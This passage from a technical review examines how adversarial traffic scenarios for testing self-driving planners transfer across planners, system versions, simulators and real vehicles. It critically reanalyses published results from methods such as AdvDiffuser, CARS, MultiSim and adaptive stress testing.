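Each target would also need three control runs: unmodified video from the same generator, random noise as strong as the perturbation, and a random manoeuvre as large as the tailored one. The random manoeuvre is the most important control for the physical hypothesis. If it harms other planners as much as the tailored manoeuvre does, the harm transfers because a nearby car makes driving harder, and searching for a manoeuvre against the source planner did not increase the harm to the target.

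## Adversaries trained once and reused on new planners

*Challenger* fixes its manoeuvres before the target drives, whereas a trained adversary reacts to the target planner during the drive. The tester also does most of the training only once. The adversary's success against a planner it wasn't trained on depends on how much it learned about traffic in general and how much about the weaknesses of its source planner.

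### AdvDiffuser: a shared traffic model and a small attack model

AdvDiffuser, the two-part generator by Xie and colleagues, pairs a large diffusion model of traffic with a small reward model. The traffic model is trained once on nuScenes recordings, and only the reward model is adjusted for a new target planner.

The traffic model gives each vehicle a latent code, as STRIVE does. It starts from random codes, removes noise over several rounds, and decodes the result into accelerations and steering angles. The reward model estimates J, the total future reward of a code. The reward is positive for a collision with the ego vehicle and negative when other vehicles hit each other or leave the road. In each round, the program shifts the code in the direction that raises J fastest:

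μ′ = μ + Σ ∇J(μ).

Here μ is the code that the traffic model alone would produce, and Σ is the variance of the noise in that round. Σ shrinks each round, so the reward model influences the outline of a manoeuvre more than its details.

The gradient passes through the reward model, not the planner, so black-box access is enough. Xie and colleagues first train the reward model on recorded drives in which the target vehicle repeats its recorded path. For a new planner, they briefly run the adversaries against it in simulation and update the reward model from the outcomes. Collision rates rose for every new planner within 90 steps of this warm-up.

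Xie and colleagues don't define a step. If it is one half-second move in the simulator, 90 steps amount to fewer than eight six-second scenes, so the warm-up would need very little simulation. They also don't compare the warm-up with a direct search that uses the same number of queries, so the result shows that the reward model can adapt quickly but not that adapting it is the best use of those queries.

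### The transfer table for a rule-based planner

Xie and colleagues tested transfer with three planners: a rule-based one that follows lanes, and two networks trained to imitate recorded drivers, SimNet and TrafficSim. They compared AdvDiffuser with AdvSim, STRIVE and Adv-RL, a network trained by reinforcement learning to control individual adversaries. The table shows the rule-based planner's collision rate for each source planner. The figures in brackets are the excess over 8.45 percent, the rule-based planner's collision rate when all other vehicles replay their recorded paths.

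| Method | Source: rule-based planner | Source: SimNet | Source: TrafficSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | 18.54% (+10.1) | 16.20% (+7.8) | 15.96% (+7.5) |
| STRIVE | 10.33% (+1.9) | 9.56% (+1.1) | 10.03% (+1.6) |
| Adv-RL | 10.56% (+2.1) | 10.74% (+2.3) | 9.62% (+1.2) |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.03% (+2.6) | 11.03% (+2.6) | 11.50% (+3.1) |

Xie and colleagues report a 13 percent drop in the raw collision rate for AdvSim with SimNet as the source. But replay alone produces almost half of AdvSim's 18.54 percent collision rate, and changing the source cannot remove those collisions. The drop is 23 percent when measured only on the excess over replay. The next table applies the same correction to the other methods.

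| Method | SimNet: change in rate | SimNet: change in excess | TrafficSim: change in rate | TrafficSim: change in excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | −13% | −23% | −14% | −26% |
| STRIVE | −7% | −41% | −3% | −16% |
| Adv-RL | +2% | +9% | −9% | −45% |
| AdvDiffuser | 0% | 0% | +4% | +18% |

For Adv-RL with SimNet as the source, Xie and colleagues print a gain of 4 percent, but their own rates give 1.7 percent.

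The corrected percentages look large because most of the excesses over replay are small. Most of the published rates correspond to whole numbers of collisions out of 426 scenes. If that was the sample, AdvSim added 43 collisions to the 36 from replay, while AdvDiffuser added 11, Adv-RL 9 and STRIVE 8. STRIVE's 41 percent loss is then about three scenes, and AdvDiffuser's 18 percent gain is two. The three smaller excesses each have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so those methods may have had almost no effect on the rule-based planner in the first place.

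AdvDiffuser's results stay stable when the source changes, as Xie and colleagues emphasise, but its attack had little effect to begin with. AdvSim lost about ten collisions, which is within one standard error, and its transferred scenarios still had three times the excess of AdvDiffuser's.

The comparison's conditions mostly match. The target and data are the same, and AdvSim's background vehicles collide at almost the same rate with either source (17.8 and 17.7 percent). AdvDiffuser's two identical rates seem to come from separate runs, because its background vehicles collided in 15.2 percent of cases in one and 14.6 percent in the other. However, Xie and colleagues don't make clear whether the reward model was warmed up on the rule-based planner before the transfer test. If it was, the unchanged 11.03 percent measures how well AdvDiffuser adapts rather than how well it transfers without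 adaptation.

Replay is also an imperfect baseline, because AdvDiffuser's traffic reacts to the ego vehicle. The same reactive traffic without the reward model would be a better control, and the rule-based planner might collide less often in it. If its collision rate there were 4 percent, for example, AdvDiffuser's excess would be 7 points, and AdvSim's loss would be 16 percent instead of 23.

The search-based methods, AdvSim and STRIVE, also got only 20 rounds per scene, compared with 75 queries and 200 steps, respectively, in their original studies. AdvDiffuser's clearest advantage is speed. It generates traffic in real time, at more than ten steps per second, while AdvSim and STRIVE have to rerun the planner repeatedly for every scene.

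### Do attacks work best on similar planners?

Xie and colleagues conclude that an attack works best against planners built like the attacker, because the attacker can predict them more accurately. Adv-RL, which has the same architecture as SimNet, fits this pattern. When trained against the rule-based planner, it caused collisions in 22.3 percent of scenes with SimNet, 21.1 percent with AdvDiffuser's own traffic model used as the driver, and 20.7 percent with TrafficSim.

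STRIVE doesn't fit this pattern. It searches the latent codes of TrafficSim, yet TrafficSim had the lowest collision rate of the three learned drivers, at 16.4 percent compared with 18.5 for SimNet and 18.8 for the diffusion model. Most of these comparisons differ by only a few scenes. Xie and colleagues also don't report base collision rates for the learned drivers, so one driver may crash more than another in any traffic.

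Comparing two attacks on the same planner avoids the problem of missing base rates, because the planner's base rate is the same in both cases. If similarity between planners matters, an attack made for SimNet should hurt TrafficSim more than an attack made for the rule-based planner does, because SimNet and TrafficSim both imitate human drivers.

| Method | TrafficSim's collision rate, source rule-based | Source SimNet | SimNet's collision rate, source rule-based | Source TrafficSim |
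|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | 20.9% | 31.7% | 20.9% | 33.3% |
| STRIVE | 16.4% | 15.5% | 18.5% | 19.5% |
| Adv-RL | 20.7% | 23.2% | 22.3% | 27.9% |
| AdvDiffuser | 17.1% | 15.5% | 19.0% | 17.4% |

For AdvSim, a source planner similar to the target adds 11 to 12 points, which is more than three standard errors with 426 scenes. This is good evidence that learned drivers share weaknesses that the rule-based planner lacks, and that AdvSim's search finds them. Adv-RL shows a smaller effect in the same direction. STRIVE and AdvDiffuser show none, perhaps because they keep traffic close to ordinary driving, which leaves less room to exploit a particular planner. A tester using AdvSim would therefore do better with a source planner that resembles the target, but the choice seems to matter little for AdvDiffuser.

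### How CARS decides whether the planner was responsible

None of these collision rates separates avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. Xiao and colleagues built their reference-driver check around their own adversary, CARS.

CARS can switch the attacking vehicle during a run. At each step, a tenth of a second long, a classifier scores the surrounding vehicles using 13 features, such as distance, closing speed and heading. A new vehicle takes over only after it has ranked first for five steps in a row, which happens in 12 to 16 percent of runs. A diffusion model generates the attacker's next actions. Xiao and colleagues pretrain it on recorded driving, then train it with reinforcement learning that rewards steady approaches and collisions.

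Xiao and colleagues count a crash against the planner only if a reference driver avoids it in a rerun with the same attacker path. The reference driver follows the planner's recorded path and can only brake. It reacts after 0.75 seconds, and its braking then builds up to at most 6 m/s². At 10 metres per second, it covers 7.5 metres before it reacts and needs at least another 10.6 metres to stop. If a stationary car appears 15 metres ahead, the reference driver hits it, so the crash doesn't count against the planner, even if there was room to steer around the car.

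The share of crashes that the reference driver avoids is therefore a lower bound on the share that were avoidable given the attacker's path. The bound is looser for crossing traffic because the reference driver brakes only for a vehicle that is ahead, moving sideways towards it, and that it is catching up with. When two alternative reference models are added, at least one of the three avoids the crash in 97.8 percent of CARS's collisions on nuScenes, and all three avoid it in 73.8 percent.

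The check can assign blame wrongly for two reasons. The reference driver starts at the speed at which the planner entered the situation, so a planner that drove too fast beforehand may be excused for a crash it caused. The adversary also follows a fixed path during the rerun and can't react. If the reference driver brakes, the real CARS adversary might slow down too and still hit it, so an avoided crash shows only that braking would have worked against that fixed path.

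CARS applies this test after the attack, and its published training reward contains no term for the reference driver. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, instead put avoidability into the training. They define

V(s) = min over driving policies of the maximum over time of h,

where h is positive whenever another vehicle comes too close. If V(s) is zero or less, at least one way of driving stays safe from state s. A network learns V from drives by several planners. The adversary then gets credit for attacking only while the ego vehicle remains in a safe state, and otherwise has to help restore safety. V describes the best possible driver, not the planner in the training loop, so the limit should remain meaningful when a tester switches planners. Chen and colleagues report that their adversary generalises across planners and environments.

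### Replacing the planner, then the roads

To test CARS on new planners, Xiao and colleagues left the adversary's network unchanged and replaced the diffusion planner it had trained against. One replacement was a simpler version of that planner, and the other was CTG, a diffusion model with a different architecture. They then ran CARS on Chinese highways (the AD4CHE dataset) and at a German roundabout (RounD), again without retraining. The collision counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the numbers of avoidable crashes.

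| Test | Collisions | Avoided by the reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| Planner from training, nuScenes | 408 | 88.7% |
| Simpler diffusion planner, nuScenes | 180 | 87.8% |
| CTG, nuScenes | 315 | 86.0% |
| Highways in China | 470 | 76.4% |
| Roundabout in Germany | 927 | 57.5% |

Xiao and colleagues take the three nuScenes results as evidence that the adversary remains effective on other planners. But the percentages are shares of the collisions that occurred, not collision rates. An adversary that hit a new planner half as often would get the same percentage if its collisions were equally avoidable.

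The collision counts suggest that something like this may have happened. If all three planners drove the same number of runs, the simpler planner had 44 percent as many collisions as the training planner, and CTG had 77 percent. Xiao and colleagues don't publish the number of runs or the planners' collision rates in ordinary traffic, so neither figure is a retained share. The test does show, more narrowly, that CARS doesn't start forcing unavoidable crashes when used against a new planner, since the percentages for the three planners differ by no more than sampling error.

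The lower percentages on highways and at the roundabout don't necessarily mean the adversary became less fair. All three reference models did worst at the roundabout, where braking alone helps less. The share of avoidable crashes that needed near-emergency braking to prevent rose from 7.2 percent on nuScenes to 15.8 percent at the roundabout. The attacker's driving was almost always physically plausible. It exceeded the limits on acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in 2.3 percent of time steps at the roundabout and in none on the highways.

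*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does report collision rates for a change of planner. Its method steers a frozen diffusion traffic model at test time and treats the planner as a black box. It lets the planner drive once in ordinary traffic, then steers only the few vehicles most likely to come into conflict with it.

A lane-following rule-based planner and the car-following rule IDM both had a collision rate of 51.4 percent, compared with 25.7 percent for BITS, a partly learned planner. Side impacts occurred in 43 percent of the lane-following planner's runs, while IDM had front, side and rear impacts about equally often. BITS crashed at a relative speed of almost 20 metres per second, compared with about 2 for the other two planners.

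Guo and colleagues regenerate the attack for each planner, so they reuse only the traffic model, not the scenarios. Their results show that one model can find failures in three different planner designs, but they don't show that those designs share any failures. Without base rates, it is also unclear whether BITS resists attacks better or just crashes less in general.

The attack also transferred from nuScenes to nuPlan without retraining, and its collision rate rose from 60.3 to 78.6 percent. The increase probably reflects the new scenes more than the attack, because a competing method's rate rose by a similar amount, from 37.1 to 57.1 percent. The attack's lead over that method shrank slightly, from 23.2 to 21.5 points.

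### From one version of a system to the next

Developers testing a new planner usually have the previous version and a record of its failures. The simplest approach is to replay those failures, but the KING retraining experiment showed that a planner can avoid many of them without becoming safer.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a network to predict failures from the records of earlier, weaker versions. Their reasoning is easiest to follow if the probability of failure separates into two factors,

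f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ),

where x is the scenario and θ the version of the system. The factor g measures how hard the scenario is for every version, and h how failure-prone the version is. Suppose an early version fails in one episode in ten and the final one in one in a thousand. Ten thousand episodes then give about 1,000 failures to learn g from with the early version, but only ten with the final one. The tester doesn't need to know h to find the hardest scenarios, because it raises or lowers every scenario's risk by the same factor.

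They tried this on a car in the TORCS racing simulator, where the scenario is the shape of the track and a failure is a collision with a wall. Random testing needed a median of 1,000 episodes to find a failure of the final version, and testing guided by the predictor needed five. Across five trained drivers, the median reduction in episodes was 198-fold. The gain in computing time was smaller, with random search taking 2.7 hours and guided search taking 1.1 minutes plus five minutes to train the predictor.

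Replaying old failures didn't work on this task. Fewer than 20 of the tracks that had caused crashes in training could also occur in the test, and the final version drove all of them safely. Knowledge of what makes a track difficult still transferred, although no individual failure did. However, the tracks had no other traffic, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if a new version fails in ways that look nothing like the old ones.

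Testing a new version with a trained attacker also differs from regression testing, which checks whether a known fault is gone. If the attacker crashes the new version, it may have found a new fault even though the old one is fixed. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from a known fault. It extracts a pattern for the cause of a failure, generates controlled variations of the scenario, and uses software execution records to exclude crashes with other causes. After an update, engineers can rerun all the variations to see whether the original fault persists. For Apollo's stop-sign fault, the variations could change the traffic while still making the car plan a new route just past the line.

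### Reusing an attacker's past solutions

The predictor from Uesato and colleagues rates a scenario before it starts, but an adversary in traffic has to choose a move at every step. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied how to reuse such an adversary. The adversary learns an action-value function Q(s, x), the total reward it can expect from making move x in state s. In the driving task, it receives a reward of 1 for a collision and a small penalty for each improbable move, so it looks for the most likely way to cause a crash.

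For a new system, they combine the value functions Q₁ to Qₖ from earlier systems with a new one, Q₀, that learns from scratch:

Q(s, x) = w₀(s) Q₀(s, x) + w₁(s) Q₁(s, x) + … + wₖ(s) Qₖ(s, x).

The attention weights w add up to 1 and depend on the state, so the adversary can rely on an old solution in one part of the road and on the new one elsewhere. Suppose an old solution assigns a value of 0.8 to stepping forward and 0.2 to waiting, while the new one assigns 0.1 and 0.5. If the old solution has a weight of 0.9, the combined values are 0.73 and 0.23, so the adversary steps forward. If its weight is 0.2, the combined values are 0.24 and 0.44, so the adversary waits.

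Corso and Kochenderfer distinguish two situations. In the first, a learning system improves from version to version, so old attacks may still work in many states. In the second, systems are about equally competent but behave differently, so an attack on one may fail on all the others even if the underlying weakness is similar. For example, one car may have a blind spot on the left and another may have one on the right.

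For comparable systems, they add two learned transformations to each old solution. One changes the state before it enters the old value function, and the other changes the values that come out:

Qᵢ(s) becomes B(Qᵢ(A(s))).

Both transformations are linear and initially leave their inputs almost unchanged. In the blind-spot example, A could mirror the pedestrian's position and B could swap the values for moving left and right. The attack that worked on one side would then work on the other without the network relearning it.

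They compare each method with an attacker trained from scratch, using three measures:

- Jumpstart is the difference in performance before any training on the new system.
- Final performance is the difference between the best levels that the two attackers reach.
- Steps to threshold is the number of training steps the reused attacker needs to come close to the best level of the attacker trained from scratch, as a share of the steps the latter needed.

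The experiments used two tasks, a gridworld in which an adversary chases an agent across a small board and a driving task in which a car has to yield to a pedestrian. Each task was run with a learning system and with a set of comparable systems. In the driving task, the learning system was a car whose blind spot shrank from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions. The comparable systems were nine cars with different blind spots, chosen so that attacks on one mostly failed on the others.

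Reusing old solutions gave a jumpstart in all four problems. The jumpstart shrank as learning systems improved from version to version. It tended to grow for comparable systems as more old solutions accumulated, probably because the new system was more likely to resemble an earlier one.

The savings in training steps varied more. In the gridworld, the basic mixture halved the steps for some versions of the learning system, and the mixture with transformations saved up to half for comparable systems. Savings of more than tenfold occurred only in the driving task with the shrinking blind spot, and only for some versions. This task is close to the best case for transfer. The blind spot always points in the same direction and each smaller one lies within the last, so an attack on its centre keeps working from version to version.

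### When old knowledge makes the search worse

Reusing old solutions can also make an attacker learn more slowly, or end with a worse result, than training from scratch, which researchers call negative transfer. In the gridworld with comparable systems, the basic mixture needed more training steps than an attacker trained from scratch because it had to learn which old solutions to ignore and could not adapt them. Adding the transformations fixed this. For learning systems in the gridworld, however, the transformations made the search slightly slower than the basic mixture, since the old solutions already worked without them.

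Fine-tuning, the most common way to reuse a network, did worse. Corso and Kochenderfer continued training the previous attacker on the new system, and in three of the four problems it ended up performing worse than an attacker trained from scratch. The exception was again the shrinking blind spot. However, they retrained only the last layer of the network, which is a harsh test of fine-tuning. If the earlier layers had learned to recognise features that mattered only for the old system, retraining the last layer couldn't correct that. When fine-tuning did match an attacker trained from scratch, it took fewer steps.

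Yang and colleagues, whose method weights failure predictors from several agents, warn that the set must contain at least one good predictor or some that combine into one. Unlike the attention weights, theirs are the same in every state, so the method can't use an old predictor only where it is right.

A tester can reduce the risk of reusing an adversary by running a fresh search alongside it. Uesato and colleagues suggest this for estimating failure rates and note that it takes at most twice as long as random testing alone. Corso and Kochenderfer's mixture includes a solution that learns from scratch for the same reason, but this didn't prevent the slowdown in the gridworld.

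The tenfold saving may not fully carry over to real traffic. The driving task has one car and one pedestrian, who at each step either keeps a constant speed or accelerates in one of four directions. The car follows a simple rule, and a single blind spot causes its failures. Each attacker trained for up to 3 million steps, so even a tenfold saving could leave hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many for a planner that needs rendered video.

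## From one simulator to another, and to a real vehicle

A crash in simulation may come from the driving system or from the way the simulator models tyres, cameras or timing. KING had a version of this problem because it searched in a simplified copy of CARLA's vehicle physics. The experiments below keep the driving system fixed, first moving scenarios between simulators and then trying them on physical cars.

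### The same pedestrian tests in two commercial simulators

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested a driver-assistance system called PeVi in two commercial car simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. PeVi warns the driver when it detects a pedestrian in or near a danger area ahead of the car. It doesn't brake or plan a path, so the study is about perception and motion, not planning.

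Each scenario has one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. It is defined by five numbers: the car's speed, the pedestrian's position along and across the road, and the pedestrian's direction and speed. A genetic algorithm searches for scenarios in which the pedestrian comes close to the car and to the danger area, and the time to collision is short. Borg and colleagues ran 40 searches of 150 minutes in each simulator, each returning ten scenarios. They call a scenario critical if the pedestrian comes within a metre of the car or within half a second of being hit. If PeVi also fails to detect the pedestrian, they count the scenario as a safety violation.

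The two simulators gave similar totals, with 229 violations among 400 scenarios in PreScan and 236 among 400 in Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator.

| | PreScan scenarios, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC scenarios, rerun in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in the first simulator | 229 | 236 |
| – still violations | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
| – still critical, but PeVi detects the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
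| – no longer critical | 106 | 24 |
| Other scenarios | 171 | 164 |
| – become violations | 38 (22%) | 0 |

The last row serves as a control. Among the PreScan scenarios, 34 percent of those that were violations in PreScan were also violations in Pro-SiVIC, compared with 22 percent of those that weren't. The 12-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so PreScan results helped predict Pro-SiVIC results, but only a little better than guessing. Among the Pro-SiVIC scenarios, 90 percent of the violations were also violations in PreScan, and none of the non-violations were. A tester could therefore have used Pro-SiVIC in place of PreScan and been right nearly every time.

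Changes in distance explain part of the asymmetry. About as many scenarios stopped being critical in one direction (125) as in the other (124), but 106 of the 125 had been violations, compared with 24 of the 124. Differences in detection explain the rest. PeVi's detections differed between the simulators in 83 of the PreScan scenarios and in none of the Pro-SiVIC ones. Borg and colleagues don't explain why. The two searches settled in different parts of the range, since the PreScan search returned no scenario with the car below 36 km/h, and the simulators' results may match better in some parts than in others.

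These disagreements arose even though the researchers had worked to make the scenes match. They used the same PeVi code and removed buildings and shadows from the PreScan scene. Some differences remained:

- The PreScan pedestrian is a man and the Pro-SiVIC pedestrian a woman, with different clothes and a different way of running.
- Mountains hide the horizon in Pro-SiVIC.
- Each simulator has its own models of sensors and of how cars and pedestrians move.
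- PeVi runs in step with PreScan, but it exchanges messages with Pro-SiVIC at its own pace and missed a fifth of them. Borg and colleagues ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result to compensate.

The study can't say how much each of these contributed.

Engineers would also have drawn different conclusions from the two simulators about what was wrong with PeVi. In PreScan, 181 of the 229 violations happened with the car above 68 km/h, which suggests that the car's speed was the problem. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed distinguished most violations from the other scenarios. The only rule that held in both simulators was that every scenario with the car above 72 km/h was a violation.

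Distance carried over between simulators better than time to collision. The shortest distance between the pedestrian and the danger area changed by at most a metre in 87 percent of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios, but the time to collision changed by more than 3.5 seconds in almost half of them. PeVi gets that time from the simulated sensor, and it defaults to four seconds if the sensor misses the pedestrian, so a single missed detection can change it completely. Borg and colleagues recommend search objectives that depend on positions rather than on a simulator's sensor models.

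### Searching in two simulators at once

They also recommend trusting results that hold in more than one simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, build this check into the search. Their method, MultiSim, runs every candidate scenario in two simulators and looks for failures that occur in both.

The tested systems are neural networks that keep a car in its lane on an empty road. A scenario is a road made of five segments, each with an angle and a length. The car fails if it strays more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane. For a road x, MultiSim computes four values:

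F(x) = (f₁(x), f₂(x), |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|, a(x)).

Here f₁ and f₂ are the car's largest deviations in the two simulators, and a(x) measures how much the road differs from roads found earlier. A genetic algorithm searches for roads that increase f₁, f₂ and a(x) while reducing the disagreement between the simulators.

Suppose the car strays 2.9 metres on road A in the first simulator but only 1.0 metre in the second. On road B, it strays 2.6 and 2.5 metres. A search using only the first simulator would rank road A higher. In MultiSim, road B scores better on both the deviation in the second simulator and the disagreement between the two. MultiSim also reports only roads that fail in both simulators, which excludes road A.

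Sorokin and colleagues tested three lane-keeping networks (DAVE-2, ViT and TCP) in three simulators (BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey). They counted a failure as confirmed if the car failed in all five runs in each simulator that the search hadn't used. On average, they confirmed 70 percent of the sampled failures from MultiSim and 47 percent of those from single-simulator search. The abstract gives the improvement as 66 percent, but 70 is 49 percent more than 47. Perhaps the abstract averages the relative gains of separate configurations.

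The comparison favors MultiSim because its failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, while failures from single-simulator search had to recur in two more. If 67 percent of single-simulator failures recur in a second simulator, and 70 percent of those recur in a third, then 47 percent (0.67 × 0.70) recur in both. In that case, a tester could match MultiSim's 70 percent by rerunning each single-simulator failure in a second simulator and keeping those that recur. An earlier method does something similar. It runs a separate search in each of two simulators, then tries each search's scenarios in the other simulator, and it reached 65 percent.

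The evidence for MultiSim is stronger on the number of failures found in a given time, where it found up to 3.4 times as many confirmed failures as the earlier method. But it didn't always beat single-simulator search on this measure. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone produced about as many confirmed failures as the best pair of simulators, along with many more that failed confirmation.

The results also depend on which simulators the tester combines. Failures found with BeamNG and Donkey recurred in Udacity 99 percent of the time for DAVE-2 and 98 percent for ViT, but only 26 percent for TCP. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80 percent, but the same pair reached only 55 percent for DAVE-2. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that combining BeamNG with Donkey exposes control errors because the two differ mainly in vehicle physics, while combining BeamNG with Udacity exposes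 perception errors because they differ in rendering.

The 99 percent is hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how often the car fails in Udacity on roads where it stayed in its lane in both BeamNG and Donkey. The researchers noticed that the car can't steer as sharply in Udacity as in the other two simulators. If it runs wide there on most roads with tight bends, almost any failure on such a road would also occur in Udacity, whatever caused it in BeamNG and Donkey.

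To save computing time, Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether BeamNG and Donkey would disagree. MultiSim then skipped roads with a predicted chance of disagreement above 70 percent. For TCP, the average number of confirmed failures per search doubled from 4.1 to 8.3, though the numbers varied widely between searches. For DAVE-2, it rose only from 23.0 to 25.3, and the share of failures that were confirmed fell from 98.5 to 92.9 percent.

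### Training backwards from a cheap crash

Running every candidate in two simulators makes little sense if one is far slower. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) do most of the search in the faster simulator and use the slower one only to adapt the result.

In their test, a car approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second as a pedestrian starts to cross. The car follows a simple rule that treats a pedestrian in the street as a vehicle ahead. A network trained by reinforcement learning acts as the adversary and controls the pedestrian's movement and the noise in the car's sensors. Like the adversary in Corso and Kochenderfer's driving task, it searches for the most likely way for a collision to happen.

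Replaying a cheap crash in the expensive simulator may fail because of a small difference in timing. Koren and colleagues instead use the saved crash as a guide for training a new adversary:

1. Start the expensive simulator ten steps before the end of the saved crash, and train the adversary until it causes a collision from there.
2. Move the starting point four steps earlier and continue the training.
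3. Repeat until the run starts at the beginning of the scenario.

Ten steps before impact, the pedestrian and the car are already close, so random variations in the last few moves soon produce a collision. At each later stage, the adversary has already learned the final moves and has to learn only the few that come before them. It can also depart from the saved crash to correct for differences between the simulators.

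The same procedure discards spurious failures, meaning crashes that happen only because the faster simulator is inaccurate. The adversary trains from each starting point for a limited number of rounds. If it finds no collision, the starting point moves back anyway, and after five such moves in a row the program rejects the crash. Runs that begin near the end are short, so most rejections should take little computing time. However, all the published case studies end in a collision, and none tests the rule on a crash known to be spurious.

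In four of the case studies, the researchers compared this method with a direct search in the expensive simulator. The two simulators differed in one respect at a time:

- Time resolution: the cheap simulator advances in steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1.
- Numerical precision: the cheap simulator rounds every position and speed to one decimal place.
- Tracking: the cheap simulator switches off the filter that smooths noisy measurements of the pedestrian.
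- Perception: the expensive simulator adds a lidar with 30 beams and a program that builds a map of occupied space from them.

The table shows the number of simulation steps until the first failure. In the simulator that needs more compute, the adversary could start untrained or from the network already trained in the simulator that needs less.

| Difference | Direct search | Cheap steps | Expensive steps, untrained start | Expensive steps, pretrained start |
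|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time resolution | 44,800 | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Numerical precision | 46,800 | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| Tracking | 44,800 | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| Perception | 135,000 | 100,000 | 6,330 | – |

With a pretrained start, the method cut the number of steps in the slower simulator by 66 percent when the two simulators differed in time resolution and by 94 percent when they differed in numerical precision. Steps in the faster simulator also take time, so the total saving depends on how long they take. For numerical precision, the method saves 43,960 slow steps but needs 57,200 fast ones, so it saves time only if a fast step takes less than 77 percent as long as a slow one. For tracking, the limit is 38 percent. For time resolution and perception, the method would save time even if both kinds of step took equally long. Real simulators usually differ in speed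 by far more than these limits require, so the time spent on fast steps rarely cancels out the saving.

The perception case was the hardest for a direct search, and it also had the largest relative reduction in steps among the cases that started with an untrained network. The two simulators represented sensor noise differently, so the pretrained network didn't fit the more compute-intensive one. The researchers set the noise to zero in the saved crash and let a new adversary learn to use noise. The new adversary still needed only 5 percent of the steps of a direct search.

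A pretrained start is also less reliable than the table suggests. Koren and colleagues mention several other attempts in which a pretrained start found no failure but an untrained one did. They suspect that the pretrained network chose nearly the same actions each time and so explored too little. They also report the step count from only one run of each method, although reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs.

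The method was also tried on an industrial system, NVIDIA's high-fidelity simulator DriveSim. After 265,450 steps in a low-fidelity simulator, it found a collision in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take about 110 hours, but nobody ran one. The car still followed the same simple rule, so the trial shows that the method can run in such a simulator but gives little evidence of whether it would succeed against a full driving stack.

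Search effort carries over here, as it did when Corso and Kochenderfer reused adversaries across versions of a system, but the final crash in the more computationally demanding simulator can look quite different from the one that started the search.

### From a neural reconstruction to a small real car

These methods all run only in simulation. Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, searched for adversarial scenarios in a reconstruction of a place and then drove in the real place. They photographed the scene from many known positions and used the photos to train a neural radiance field, a model that stores colour and density throughout a space and can render the view from any camera position.

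They then inserted objects into the reconstruction and optimised the objects' colours to make an image-based driving network steer off course. Because the reconstruction is differentiable, they could backpropagate from the car's path through the driving network and the rendered image to the colours. This requires white-box access to the network. Like other image perturbations, the colours affect the car only through the network's response to the image, so the attack should be especially sensitive to rendering errors.

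The first target was a junction in CARLA, with two small cars and three fire hydrants as the inserted objects. In that test, the attack could also move the objects. The second was a real remote-controlled car on a square indoor track. In one version of the track test, software added the texture to the car's camera feed while the car drove. In the other, a monitor beside the track displayed the texture, so the car's camera had to capture it from a physical screen.

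The researchers measured the total deviation from the reference path and averaged it over five attacks. The final column gives the share of the reconstruction's excess deviation that was retained. The two real-car tests use the same baseline.

| Test | No attack | Attack in the reconstruction | Attack in the target scene | Random texture in the target scene | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
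| CARLA, straight | 1,166 | 2,347 | 1,702 | 1,193 | 45% |
| CARLA, right turn | 1,315 | 4,105 | 2,101 | 1,476 | 28% |
| CARLA, left turn | 1,448 | 4,125 | 2,240 | 1,158 | 30% |
| Real car, camera feed | 48 | 157 | 248 | 46 | 183% |
| Real car, monitor | 48 | 157 | 76 | 47 | 26% |

In CARLA, the attacks kept between a quarter and a half of their effect and were clearly worse for the driver than random textures. In the camera-feed test, they also clearly affected a real car, which deviated even more than in the reconstruction. The monitor test is much weaker evidence, because individual attacks varied so much that the average excess of 28 has a standard error of about 21. The car did leave the track on some of these runs. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues think the screen altered the colours.

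The researchers trained the driving network on images from both the reconstruction and the target scene so that small visual flaws alone wouldn't confuse it, which probably helped the attacks transfer. Someone testing somebody else's planner can't train it this way, and might find attacks that exploit the reconstruction's flaws but have no effect on the road.

### Simulated failures on a test track

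Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detailed copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, in the LGSVL simulator. They then ran Apollo 3.5, an early version of the Baidu stack that SafePlanner tested, both in the simulator and in a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ, at the actual site.

In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The runs differ in when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. A run counts as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian come within 2.5 metres. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so this leaves a small margin.

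The researchers simulated 1,294 cases, of which 2 percent were unsafe. They picked seven to run on the track and used a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

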